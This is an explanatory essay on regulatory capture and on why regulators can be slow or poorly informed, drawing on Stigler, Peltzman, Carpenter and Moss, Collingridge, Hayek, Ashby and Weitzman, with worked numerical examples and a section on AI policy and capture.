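One school of economists holds that it is normal for a company to ask for regulation so that it can write the rules. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a product, and did not think officials were unusually corrupt. The state can force people to pay or obey, which even the richest company can't do. Companies want to use that power and politicians need votes and money, so the two sides trade. The result is usually called *capture*, which means that regulation is steered towards the interests of the regulated industry or another special interest, and away from the public's.

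Stigler expected industries to prefer rules that keep newcomers out over cash from the state, because cash would attract newcomers to share it. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers 5 billion dollars a year or more in higher prices. By his figures, the industry would have been as happy with 2.5 billion in cash if refiners had not had to share it with every new refinery. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

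### Concentrated gains and spread costs

Stigler draws on the economist Mancur Olson to explain why a democracy would agree to this. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

Suppose a rule is worth 100 million dollars to one firm and costs 100 million people 2 dollars each, so the public loses twice what the firm gains. The firm will spend up to 100 million dollars to get the rule, but a citizen who spends an hour reading about it has probably given up more than 2 dollars' worth of time. The citizens could match the firm's spending by each paying 1 dollar into a common fund, and each would be 1 dollar better off if they won. But someone who pays nothing saves the same 2 dollars if the rule fails, and one missing dollar won't change the outcome. So hardly anyone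 pays, and the rule passes. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, describes the contest as one between ignorant, unorganised consumers and well-informed, organised producers.

Elections don't reliably correct regulatory capture. A politician who turns down ten large industries makes ten determined enemies, while most of the people she has protected never hear about it. Stigler thought she also couldn't win office on the combined support of everyone who mildly dislikes oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary naval shipyards.

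Citizens face the same kind of collective action problem as the fish farms on the lake. This complicates the case for regulation, because the public has to solve its own collective action problem to keep the regulator honest.

Taken literally, though, Stigler's theory overstates how far regulation serves industry. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that industries opposed much of the environmental and consumer regulation of the period, often without success. A few years later the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, two industries whose barriers to newcomers had been Stigler's best examples.

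Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman corrected the theory in 1976. In his version, a politician wants support from customers as well as the industry, and chooses the rule that brings in the most support overall. In an invented example, a ferry company with no rivals spends 20 on each passenger and sells fewer tickets as the fare rises.

| Fare | Tickets sold | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 |
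| 25 | 75 | 375 |
| 55 | 45 | 1,575 |
| 60 | 40 | 1,600 |

Without regulation, the company charges 60, the fare that maximises its profit. If a regulator cuts the fare to 55, every passenger saves 5 and the company loses less than 2 per cent of its profit, so the regulator gains far more goodwill than it loses. Raising the fare from 20 to 25 gives the company nearly a quarter of its maximum profit. A regulator who needs support from both sides will therefore set a fare between 20 and 60, depending on how much each side's support is worth. The industry doesn't get everything it wants, and passengers of a monopoly may be better off than they would be without a regulator, but the same regulator makes passengers worse off if competition would have kept the fare at 20.

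A study that helped start this line of research now fits Peltzman's version of the theory better than Stigler's. In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without regulators, and found hardly any difference. Peltzman reported in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that they had coded a variable wrongly. The corrected estimate was that regulation lowered prices by about a quarter, though it remained statistically weak.

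### What would prove capture

Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who benefited from it. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, and he found that the limits were stricter where railway journeys were shorter and trucks competed with trains. He took this as a sign of the railways' influence. Carrigan and Coglianese report a rival explanation by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Sparsely populated states have longer railway journeys and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have produced the same pattern. An innocent reason is harder to find for the rule in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

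Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. Any rule makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They ask for three things from whoever makes the charge:

1. An account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
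3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first requirement is hard to meet because, as the legal scholar Engstrom (2013) notes, people can present almost any policy as serving the public. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket measuring the public interest by the laws that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency departs from its instructions, but it would miss cases where the industry wrote those instructions. The third requirement is also hard to meet because companies rarely record their intentions, and Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases.

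How much proof of capture to demand should depend on how the finding will be used. Someone who wants to abolish an agency because its industry controls it ought to meet the full standard, but protecting the agency against influence requires much less proof, just as a bank can install a safe without first proving that its cashiers steal.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a rule brings benefits of 500 and costs of 300. If industry influence destroys 120 of the benefits, the public is still 80 better off than with no rule, and the capture is weak. If it destroys 250, the public is 50 worse off, and the capture is strong. Scrapping the rule would help only in the strong case. In the book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they say they suspect such cases are quite rare.

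Even when an industry has captured its regulator, scrapping the rule may be the wrong answer. An industry can also use its influence to get too little regulation, and abolishing the regulator would then give firms what they wanted. Carpenter and Moss call this kind of influence *corrosive capture*, and believe it has become more common than the kind Stigler described. Their examples include rulings from the 1990s and early 2000s in which federal banking agencies exempted national banks from state mortgage laws.

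### How influence reaches the regulator

*Money* is the most obvious way to capture a regulator. Stigler listed campaign contributions, fund-raising and jobs for party workers. He also guessed that many politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers, which makes a congressman's law firm a convenient place to send payment. Companies can also use money to threaten a regulator with years of litigation or a well-funded campaign against its political allies.

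The prospect of *jobs after office* influences regulators more slowly. Carpenter and Moss mention an American telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured the industry and left just over a year later for a senior post at a company the agency regulated. They consider capture plausible in this case but not proven. Ambition can also encourage enforcement. The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), observed that government lawyers will tend to bring cases against an industry if doing so can raise their future earnings.

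*Dependence on information* can lead even an honest regulator to favour an industry. The political scientist Nolan McCarty showed how in a model that Moss and Carpenter summarise. Officials in a complicated field need knowledge that only the industry has, and companies can exploit that need. The resulting policy may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. McCarty's remedy is to offer specialists government careers that don't depend on the companies.

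A *shared outlook* is the hardest channel to detect. Officials who deal with an industry every day come to see the public interest as the industry sees it, which James Kwak, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls cultural capture. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would take the railways' view more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, though Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer expected. Kwak suggests recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and paying some staff to argue against the prevailing view. A contributor to ProMarket who flatly rejects Stigler's rule also argues that it nearly always matters a great deal whether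 regulators think a regulation will do good, so researchers should find out which information regulators trust and why.

*Alliances between campaigners and firms* are the subject of Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because they shut down the competition. The Baptists supply a moral argument that the bootleggers could never make. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle noted that scholars had used the idea to explain subjects as diverse as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. This range is impressive but a little worrying, since nearly every law has both a moral defender and somebody who profits. Finding a bootlegger doesn't show that the Baptists are mistaken. A company that makes filters would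 support a rule requiring the fish farms on the lake to use them, and the farms would still be better off with the rule.

Several of the remedies act directly on Olson's problem. In the 2-dollar example, a public advocate's office with a budget of 10 million dollars would cost each citizen 10 cents. Taxes pay for it, so nobody can leave the bill to others, and it has to defeat only one such rule to save each citizen 2 dollars. Independent funding for the regulator and for outside experts similarly lets them disagree with the industry without risking their income. Moss and Carpenter add that consumer representatives do best when they have expertise and agree on what they want. The press can help by making a small loss interesting enough for people to read about. Stigler saw no use in preaching to commissioners, and said in 1971 that the only way to get a different commission was to change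 its political support and what its members gained by serving the industry. He was being pessimistic, but these remedies try to make those changes.

### Why AI may be especially exposed

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that the AI industry is particularly prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The law professor Dickinson takes up these reasons in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) and adds that hiring engineers would only partly close the gap in knowledge. The most important facts, such as how users behave and how a company weighs one risk against another, are held inside the firms. Officials therefore have to ask the firms, which can describe their own procedures as best practice and leave smaller rivals to copy them at great expense.

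Dickinson's main example is the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A rich property developer was paying for a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried through their own law to head it off, using some wording from lobbyists. The law had vague definitions and useful exceptions, and its costs fell most heavily on small companies. Dickinson concludes that the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". But he grants that the Act meaningfully expanded users' rights, so his own account shows weak capture at most. The developer also spent his own money on a benefit spread across millions of people, which Olson's logic makes unlikely, and the threat of a popular vote was enough to make the legislature act.

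Some critics of AI policy charge that safety rules protect the leading companies. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares advocates of AI safety to the Baptists in Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, because their warnings help established firms get rules that keep others out. Safety rules can certainly have this effect. A safety procedure that costs 5 million dollars a year takes half the revenue of a company that brings in 10 million, but only 0.05 per cent of the revenue of one that brings in 10 billion. Exempting small developers solves this problem, but perhaps only for a while. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes competing private overseers in place of a central regulator, Ball (2025) points out that a threshold set at today's most capable models will in time cover the models of much smaller firms.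 Ball would rather apply rules to the leading companies than to models above a fixed size.

The other charge is that companies talk about safety to avoid rules. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that techniques companies present as protecting people, such as training on synthetic data, can also help them put their activities beyond existing law. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation of AI, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and ten named influence over academic research. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* counted 249 instances of suspected capture in 100 articles published around four events in AI policy. Neither the interviews nor the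 count would meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because an expert's suspicion or a newspaper's report of lobbying doesn't establish that policy changed.

Influence over the agenda is difficult to prove because the evidence is what people don't discuss. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences and found that about 10 out of 18,000 in 2025 dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. They attribute this partly to the industry's hold on academic research, and note that companies have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. They also offer more innocent explanations, such as that addiction develops over many conversations and is therefore harder to detect than an obscene image, which a program can spot at once.

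The two charges are compatible, because a company may prefer no rules but settle for rules that its rivals can't afford. A critic therefore has to look at who would bear the costs of a particular rule and what the company asked legislators to remove from it.

People who agree that companies have too much influence disagree about the remedy. Dickinson wants legislatures to do less and leave new technology mostly to the courts and long-standing general law. Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025), in *AI Policy for Whom?*, want policy to confront capitalist interests and put technological infrastructure under democratic control. Evidence of influence can't settle this disagreement, which is about whether courts or democratic bodies would resist companies' influence any better.

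### The regulator as an optimising system

Even if no company influences a regulator, its officials still have targets of their own. When Yandle joined the federal government in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected to teach regulators some economics, and was surprised to find that many of them already knew quite a bit. He decided that they were trying to minimise their own risk of making a mistake, the work of enforcement and the anger of legislators, rather than the cost of compliance. A simple uniform rule reduces both the risk of mistakes and the work of enforcement. One such rule made petrochemical plants reduce emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a single target for the whole plant would have cleaned the air as much for far less money.

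An agency can therefore have a proxy, just as a company does. If it judges itself by the number of inspections it completes, its inspectors will favour short and easy ones. It also lacks some of the restraints companies face, since people who dislike its service can't go elsewhere. The objection is serious for anyone who expects a regulator to supply the detached judgement that the market lacks.

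Capture is less serious if the regulator also has to answer to others. An agency doesn't lose its place to a more ruthless rival whenever it shows restraint, so it is under less of one of the pressures that make companies run away. American courts can strike down a rule that rests on weak evidence. A White House office compares the costs and benefits of major rules, and contributors to Carpenter and Moss's book think it is hard to capture because it deals with every industry at once. Judges and the White House officials also rely on proxies, but different ones, and a company that wants a bad rule must get it past all of them. These checks have limits in a technical field. Moss and Carpenter warn that if several agencies have to share a small number of experts, each may end up more dependent on the industry than a single agency would have been.

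Unlike the agencies, the state itself does have rivals. A government that restrains its AI developers may worry that another country will get ahead. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a longer-term concern. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, do the work and fill the army, and because an order has no effect if enough officials refuse to carry it out. If AI systems take over most of these roles, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want, and citizens will have fewer ways to influence them. This could happen through a long series of decisions that each looked sensible at the time, without any machine seizing power.

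In Peltzman's model, the ferry regulator keeps the fare below 60 only because it values the passengers' support. If most tax revenue came from a few AI companies and the government no longer needed the passengers for anything, the fare would gradually rise to 60 even without bribery.

Dependence can't be the whole reason that some governments behave well, because states have often treated people badly while depending on their labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to that of countries that live on oil revenue and can neglect their taxpayers. Norway has a large income from oil and is still a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil, which suggests that the order of events matters. If so, people who fear what a future state might do with its regulators have reason to set up the courts, advocates and independent budgets early, while governments still need their citizens'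 work and taxes.

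## The objection that regulation is slow and ill-informed

Even an honest, well-funded regulator can fail. Critics complain that rules come too late and that the people who write them know too little, often without separating the two problems. A regulator could know exactly which filter the fish farms needed but order it after the fish had died, or it could act on the first day and order the wrong filter. Faster procedures would help only in the first case.

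Regulators' lateness and ignorance are connected, though, because waiting is one way to learn. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) about this connection.

### Too early to know, too late to act

The *Collingridge dilemma* is that people can easily control a technology only before they know what harm it will do. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once the need is obvious, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a technology policy blog, treats this as much the same thing as the "pacing problem", which is that technology tends to change faster than law. Slow lawmaking is only part of the problem, however, because even a parliament that could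 pass any law overnight would not know which law to pass in the early days of a technology.

Technologies get harder to control over time, partly for political reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that people and institutions adapt to a technology, and that those who gain an interest in keeping it then obstruct control. For example, families who have bought houses they can reach only by car will vote against rules that make driving expensive, even if they dislike exhaust fumes.

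Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma rather than concluding that control is hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies, which take up much of his work. He wanted people to choose technologies that they could easily abandon if the choice proved mistaken. These have low fixed costs, so abandoning them wastes little money, and users discover their faults quickly. They also come in many small units, because a country can close one small power station more easily than it can give up a few enormous ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

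A regulator can apply these tests without predicting any particular harm. It only needs to know how hard a mistake would be to undo, which it can partly judge from experience with similar technologies. But large, inflexible systems are often cheaper to run than flexible ones as long as nothing goes wrong.

Entrenchment can also hide the evidence that a choice was mistaken. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build more power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which confirms the forecast. Competition can have a similar effect, because rivals who all expect the same technology to win will work on improving it and not on the alternatives.

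Rules can also become entrenched. A company that has spent heavily on complying with a rule has a reason to oppose its repeal, which would let new rivals avoid the expense. Anyone who uses the dilemma to argue for early regulation therefore has to explain how a mistaken rule would be corrected.

### How much a delay costs

*Regulatory lag* is the time between the appearance of a harm and the enforcement of a rule against it. If a harm doubles every *d* months and the lag is *L* months, the harm grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the rule is enforced. For example, a harm that doubles every year becomes 2^7 = 128 times as large during a seven-year lag.

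| Harm doubles every | Growth during a 2-year delay | Growth during a 7-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times | 16,384 times |
| 12 months | 4 times | 128 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 11 times |
| 5 years | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |

These delays are only illustrations, and real ones range from seconds, for an automatic trading halt, to decades. Shortening the delay by six months leaves a harm only about 7 per cent smaller if it doubles every five years, but half as large if it doubles every six months.

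The formula also shows how early an authority has to start. Suppose that a harm doubles yearly and a rule takes seven years. To have the rule in force before the harm passes some tolerable level, the authority must begin when the harm is at 1/128 of that level, or 0.8 per cent. If it waits until the harm reaches a tenth of the tolerable level, the harm will be nearly 13 times the tolerable level when the rule arrives. This illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, because a harm at 0.8 per cent of the tolerable level is hard to detect and even harder to prove.

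Nothing doubles for ever, so the formula exaggerates the harm from long delays. A video site that already reaches 5 per cent of the population can grow only twentyfold. If it doubles every year, it reaches everyone in a little more than four years. If a rule takes seven years to arrive, the harm by then is 20 times its original level, not 128 times.

### Why a late correction can overshoot

A late rule may also be too strict. Engineers control many machines by *negative feedback*, in which they measure how far the machine is from where it should be and correct in proportion. This method depends on up-to-date measurements. Chin and colleagues list lagging indicators and badly timed actions among the ways control fails.

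Suppose a lake receives 8 tonnes more waste a year than it should, taking into account both the damage and the cost of cleaning. Every year the authority orders a change equal to the excess in its latest figures, which are a year old. In year 0 they show the previous year's excess, which was also 8 tonnes.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste above the right level (tonnes) | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

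The first order brings the waste to the right level in year 1, but the figures still show an excess of 8, so the authority orders another cut and the farms spend money on extra cleaning that isn't worth its cost. Two years later the authority sees the mistake in the figures. It then relaxes the rule for a year too long and ends up back where it started. The cycle repeats forever, although each order is reasonable given the figures.

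The authority can avoid overshooting by correcting only a quarter of the excess each year. The waste then falls from 8 to 6, 4, 2.5 and 1.5. The economist Martin Weitzman noted in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that planners who search for the right setting by trial and error face the same choice, since their steps must be large enough to reach it in a reasonable time but small enough to settle there.

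Small steps suit a harm that stays roughly constant. If the waste is doubling, from 4 last year to 8 this year and 16 next year, a cut of a quarter of last year's figure reduces next year's waste only to 15. A late regulator of a fast-growing harm may therefore have to choose between overshooting and falling behind, unless it can forecast. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, recommends acting before a disturbance when it is predictable and adapting afterwards when it isn't. Neither approach works well for harms that are both fast and unpredictable.

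### Knowledge that nobody can collect

The classic argument that officials know too little is older than Collingridge's and does not concern new technology. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy depends on "never exists in concentrated or integrated form". Different people each hold scraps of it, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty, and much of it is out of date within days.

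A central board can't solve this problem by collecting statistics, because statistics group together things that differ in place or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who knows the circumstances and can act on them at once.

The man on the spot still needs to know something about the rest of the world, and Hayek thought he could learn enough from prices. Suppose a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, and tens of thousands of people use less tin or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know why it has become scarce.

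This is a powerful argument against a government that tries to run an economy, but it has less force against one that tries to limit an externality, because prices carry information only about things that people have to pay for. Tin has owners, who charge more when it is scarce. Nobody charges the fish farms for dirtying the lake, so no price reflects the damage. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours as compatible with competition.

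Hayek's argument matters for the choice of rule. An authority that prescribes a particular filter has to know which filter suits each farm. If it charges 3 for unfiltered waste instead, each farmer can use her own knowledge to find the cheapest way to avoid the charge. Yandle was annoyed by a uniform rule for every chimney in a petrochemical plant. That rule was a mistake of the kind Hayek described, because the plant's managers knew which chimneys they could clean cheaply and the officials did not.

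The authority must still find out that the damage is 3. Some of that knowledge is also dispersed among swimmers and neighbours, but much of it is scientific. Hayek granted that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge available, though he added that somebody has to choose the experts. Genus and Stirling give an example of how this can go wrong, which Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem" after the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s. Kehoe's findings set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

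With the most advanced AI, a few companies hold most of the knowledge that officials lack, and a legislature can order them to hand over their test results. This is almost the reverse of Hayek's difficulty, in which knowledge about a good such as tin is scattered among too many people for a legislature to order them all to report it.

### Too few responses

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), gave a more abstract reason why a regulator may fail. Under his *law of requisite variety*, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. Gershenson gives the example of a robot that fits four types of screw and so has to distinguish four situations and act differently in each. If the factory introduces two new types, the robot has to do this for six situations.

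A small example shows what happens when a regulator has too few responses. A reservoir keeper wants the water to end at the same height after every storm. A storm raises the water by 1 to 6 metres. The keeper's gate has two settings, and opening it lowers the water by 3 metres.

| Storm raises the water by | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final rise with the gate shut | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
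| Final rise with the gate open | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Keeper's best choice | shut: 1 | shut: 2 | shut: 3 | open: 1 | open: 2 | open: 3 |

With two settings, the keeper can reduce six possible outcomes to three, and no amount of skill will reduce them further. At any one setting, different storms leave the water at different heights. Each height can therefore result from at most two storms, one with the gate shut and one with it open, so six storms produce at least 6/2 = 3 heights. A gate with six settings, which lowered the water by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres, would let the keeper leave it 1 metre up every time.

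Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* states the general rule in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(E) is the variety of outcomes, V(D) is the variety of disturbances and V(R) is the variety of responses. K is buffering, such as a marsh beside the reservoir would provide, which absorbs disturbances without anyone having to respond. Policies that aim to make society more resilient work by raising K.

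To have variety in Ashby's sense, a regulator must be able to tell situations apart as well as have the legal powers to respond to them. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents, noting that the smaller of the two abilities sets the limit. An agency that can impose fines and suspend or recall products, but can't distinguish a dangerous product from a safe one, is in effect no better equipped than an agency with a single response.

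The law doesn't fix the number of disturbances, so a small agency that oversees a large industry can make its task easier by reducing that number at the source. If a dam upstream limits every rise in the water to either 1 or 2 metres, a gate that lowers the water by either 0 or 1 metre can always keep the rise at 1 metre. A ban on leaded petrol works like the dam. Inspectors test the fuel, and don't need a separate response for each engine, road and playground that the lead might reach. Caps on quantities also reduce what a regulator has to deal with. For example, an authority that permits only three designs of nuclear reactor doesn't have to understand any others.

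The disturbances may also be less varied than they look. A thousand websites that all maximise watch time may do much the same harm, and one rule might deal with most of it. The regulator can also set the result it wants and let each company decide how to achieve it. The regulator then needs only enough variety to check the result.

A regulator that simplifies its task by permitting only three designs also forbids a fourth that might have been better. And unlike a storm, a company with something to gain will look for products that the rules don't cover. A regulator of clever optimisers therefore has to expect its own rules to increase the number of disturbances.

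### Taxes and limits when costs are uncertain

Even a simple rule has to set a number, and officials may not know the right one because they don't know what compliance will cost. Weitzman's paper, the standard formal treatment of this problem, shows which kind of rule leads to smaller losses when officials lack this information.

An authority can set a tax and let firms decide how much to clean up, or it can fix the quantity and accept whatever that costs. If the authority knew all the costs and benefits, the two would be equivalent, because for every quantity there is a tax that produces it. Weitzman therefore rejected the common view that taxes need less information, arguing that finding the right tax takes exactly the same knowledge as finding the right quantity.

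The two differ when the authority makes a mistake. Suppose that each further tonne of cleaning costs *c* more than the tonne before, and brings a benefit *b* smaller than the tonne before. The authority has estimated the cost of an extra tonne correctly on average, but with an error whose variance (its average squared size) is σ². The expected advantage of a tax over a quantity limit is then

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

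The tax is better than the limit when c is larger than b, and worse when c is smaller. If σ² is zero, the authority knows the costs and the choice doesn't matter.

For example, let c be 3, and suppose that an extra tonne of cleaning turns out to cost 6 more than the authority expected. Under a tax, firms clean 2 tonnes less than planned (6/3). Under a limit, they clean as much as planned. The best amount lies between the two and depends on how quickly the damage rises as firms clean less.

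| | Damage rises gently (b = 1) | Damage rises steeply (b = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Best reduction in cleaning | 1.5 tonnes | 0.67 tonnes |
| Reduction under a tax | 2 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| Reduction under a limit | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from using a tax | 0.5 | 8 |
| Loss from using a limit | 4.5 | 2 |
| Advantage of the tax | 4 | −6 |

The losses are the same if cleaning turns out to be 6 cheaper, so σ² is 36 and the formula gives the same 4 and −6.

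When damage rises gently, the exact amount of cleaning isn't critical. Making firms meet the target at any price would be wasteful, and a tax lets them do less when cleaning proves expensive. When damage rises steeply, a small shortfall does great harm, and an authority that sets a tax can't be sure firms will clean enough. Weitzman gives the examples of a river about to become unfit for swimming and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. In the rescue, it would be foolish to offer a price per flight and hope that enough pilots turn up, even if ordering particular airlines to fly is inefficient.

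Weitzman also observed that taxes can be a disastrous choice far more often than limits can. The disadvantage of a tax grows without bound as b grows or as c approaches zero. When c is near zero, firms have nearly constant costs, and they respond to a slightly wrong tax by cleaning far too much or far too little. But a tax compares better with a limit when there are many firms whose costs vary independently, since the firms that can clean cheaply then do most of the cleaning.

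The result only partly answers the objection about knowledge. The authority can be wrong about costs and still choose sensibly, but it has to know roughly whether damage rises faster than costs do. If uncertainty about the damage is unrelated to uncertainty about the costs, it drops out of the formula because it harms both kinds of rule equally. That harm may still be serious, and a theorem about how best to limit a product is little help to an authority that has no idea whether the product is dangerous.

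The formula also assumes that the authority cannot change its choice for some time. Weitzman noted that the choice between taxes and limits would not matter if officials could revise a rule continuously and firms responded at once. The harm caused by a regulator's lack of information therefore depends on how slow the regulator is.

### Permission first or correction later

One response to this ignorance is to let people try things. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, calls this *permissionless innovation* and defends it in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that developers should be free to release new technologies without asking anyone, and that society should deal with problems as they arise. In an interview with the Manhattan Institute, he said innovators should be "innocent until proven guilty". He contrasts this with the *precautionary principle*, which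 in his account forbids or restricts an innovation until its developers can prove that it will do no harm.

Thierer's case is strongest on the point where Collingridge was most pessimistic, the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects. If nobody can predict them, an early rule is a guess, and people learn the effects by using the technology. *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer's article in Reason magazine, argues that strict precaution would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were very risky at first and became safer through constant trial and error. Thierer also argues that a society that bases its policy on worst-case outcomes will never see the best outcomes.

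Few defenders of precaution demand proof that a product is harmless. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *Permissionless Innovation vs. the Precautionary Principle*, which opposes the principle, quotes a much milder definition from Britannica, under which the principle only legitimises preventive measures against potential risks. Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* describes a study that recommends the language of precaution partly to get rid of caricatures such as the demand for proof. Technology Liberation Front's *Does "Permissionless Innovation" Even Mean Anything* (2017), which also opposes the principle, admits that it has many versions and that neither camp has a widely shared definition of technological harm.

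The more important reply is that people can't undo some harm. Trial and error works if people survive the error and can correct it. Engineers could study a crashed plane and build a better one, but nobody can take back the lead in roadside soil or bring back an extinct species of fish.

In an invented example, a product brings benefits of 10 a year for 20 years but has a one-in-ten chance of also doing damage of 50 a year. A year of use would reveal the damage, and the authority would then withdraw the product. A year of study before release would also reveal it.

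| Expected net benefit over 20 years | Damage ends when the product goes | Damage lasts all 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 176 | 81 |
| Study for a year, then release if safe | 171 | 171 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Thierer is right if the damage ends with the product, because waiting then wastes 5, but waiting gains 90 if the damage lasts. That gain depends entirely on what can be learned from the study. If only use can reveal the damage, as Thierer's examples of planes and cars suggest, a year's delay merely postpones the same gamble, and releasing at once is better than never releasing. But if the lasting damage is 100 a year instead of 50, release has an expected value of −19, and a permanent ban is the best choice. The two sides therefore disagree largely about facts, namely how bad and how lasting the worst case is, and how much anyone can learn about it beforehand.

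The table assumes that the authority withdraws a harmful product after one year. If withdrawal takes seven years, because the law is slow or because people have come to depend on the product, the value of releasing at once falls from 176 to 152, even if the harm stops when the product is withdrawn. Studying the product first is better whenever withdrawal takes longer than two and a quarter years. Permissionless innovation therefore relies on a regulator or a court to stop a harmful product quickly once the harm is known. If the law is as slow as the objection claims, the case for waiting until harm appears is weaker.

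## Alternatives to a central regulator

Someone has to be able to stop a harmful product, but that need not be a regulator that writes rules in advance. Some people who accept that optimising systems can do serious harm would rather hold companies liable in court. Others would license private bodies to write the rules, let the participants govern themselves, or prepare society to withstand the damage. All four alternatives still need a public authority in some role.

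### Paying for harm afterwards

The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with rules in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). In principle, a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no official needs to know what those precautions are. Shavell named four conditions that decide whether this works in practice:

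1. *Who knows more about the risk.* If the company understands its own process better than officials do, it is better placed to choose the precautions.
2. *Whether the company can pay.* It can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.
3. *Whether victims will sue.* They may not if each has lost only a little, if the harm takes decades to appear, or if they can't show who caused it.
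4. *What administration costs.* Courts do most of their work after an accident, whereas a regulator also has to supervise companies that would never have had one.

Knowledge and administrative cost usually favour liability. The main reasons for regulation are companies that can't pay and companies that nobody will sue.

In a hypothetical example, a factory can spend 1 million to line a chemical tank, which cuts the chance of a leak from 10 to 2 per cent. A leak would cause 20 million in damage, so the lining prevents 1.6 million in expected damage. The lining is worth its price, but the factory may not buy it.

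| The factory's position | Expected damages the lining saves it | Does it pay to buy the lining? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay in full, and victims always win | 1.6 million | Yes |
| It owns only 10 million | 0.8 million | No |
| It can pay in full, but victims win half the time | 0.8 million | No |
| It owns only 10 million, and victims win half the time | 0.4 million | No |

If victims win only half the time, a court can double the damages when they win, just as an authority can raise its fines to make up for offenders it doesn't catch. But a factory that owns only 10 million can't pay more than that, however high the damages are.

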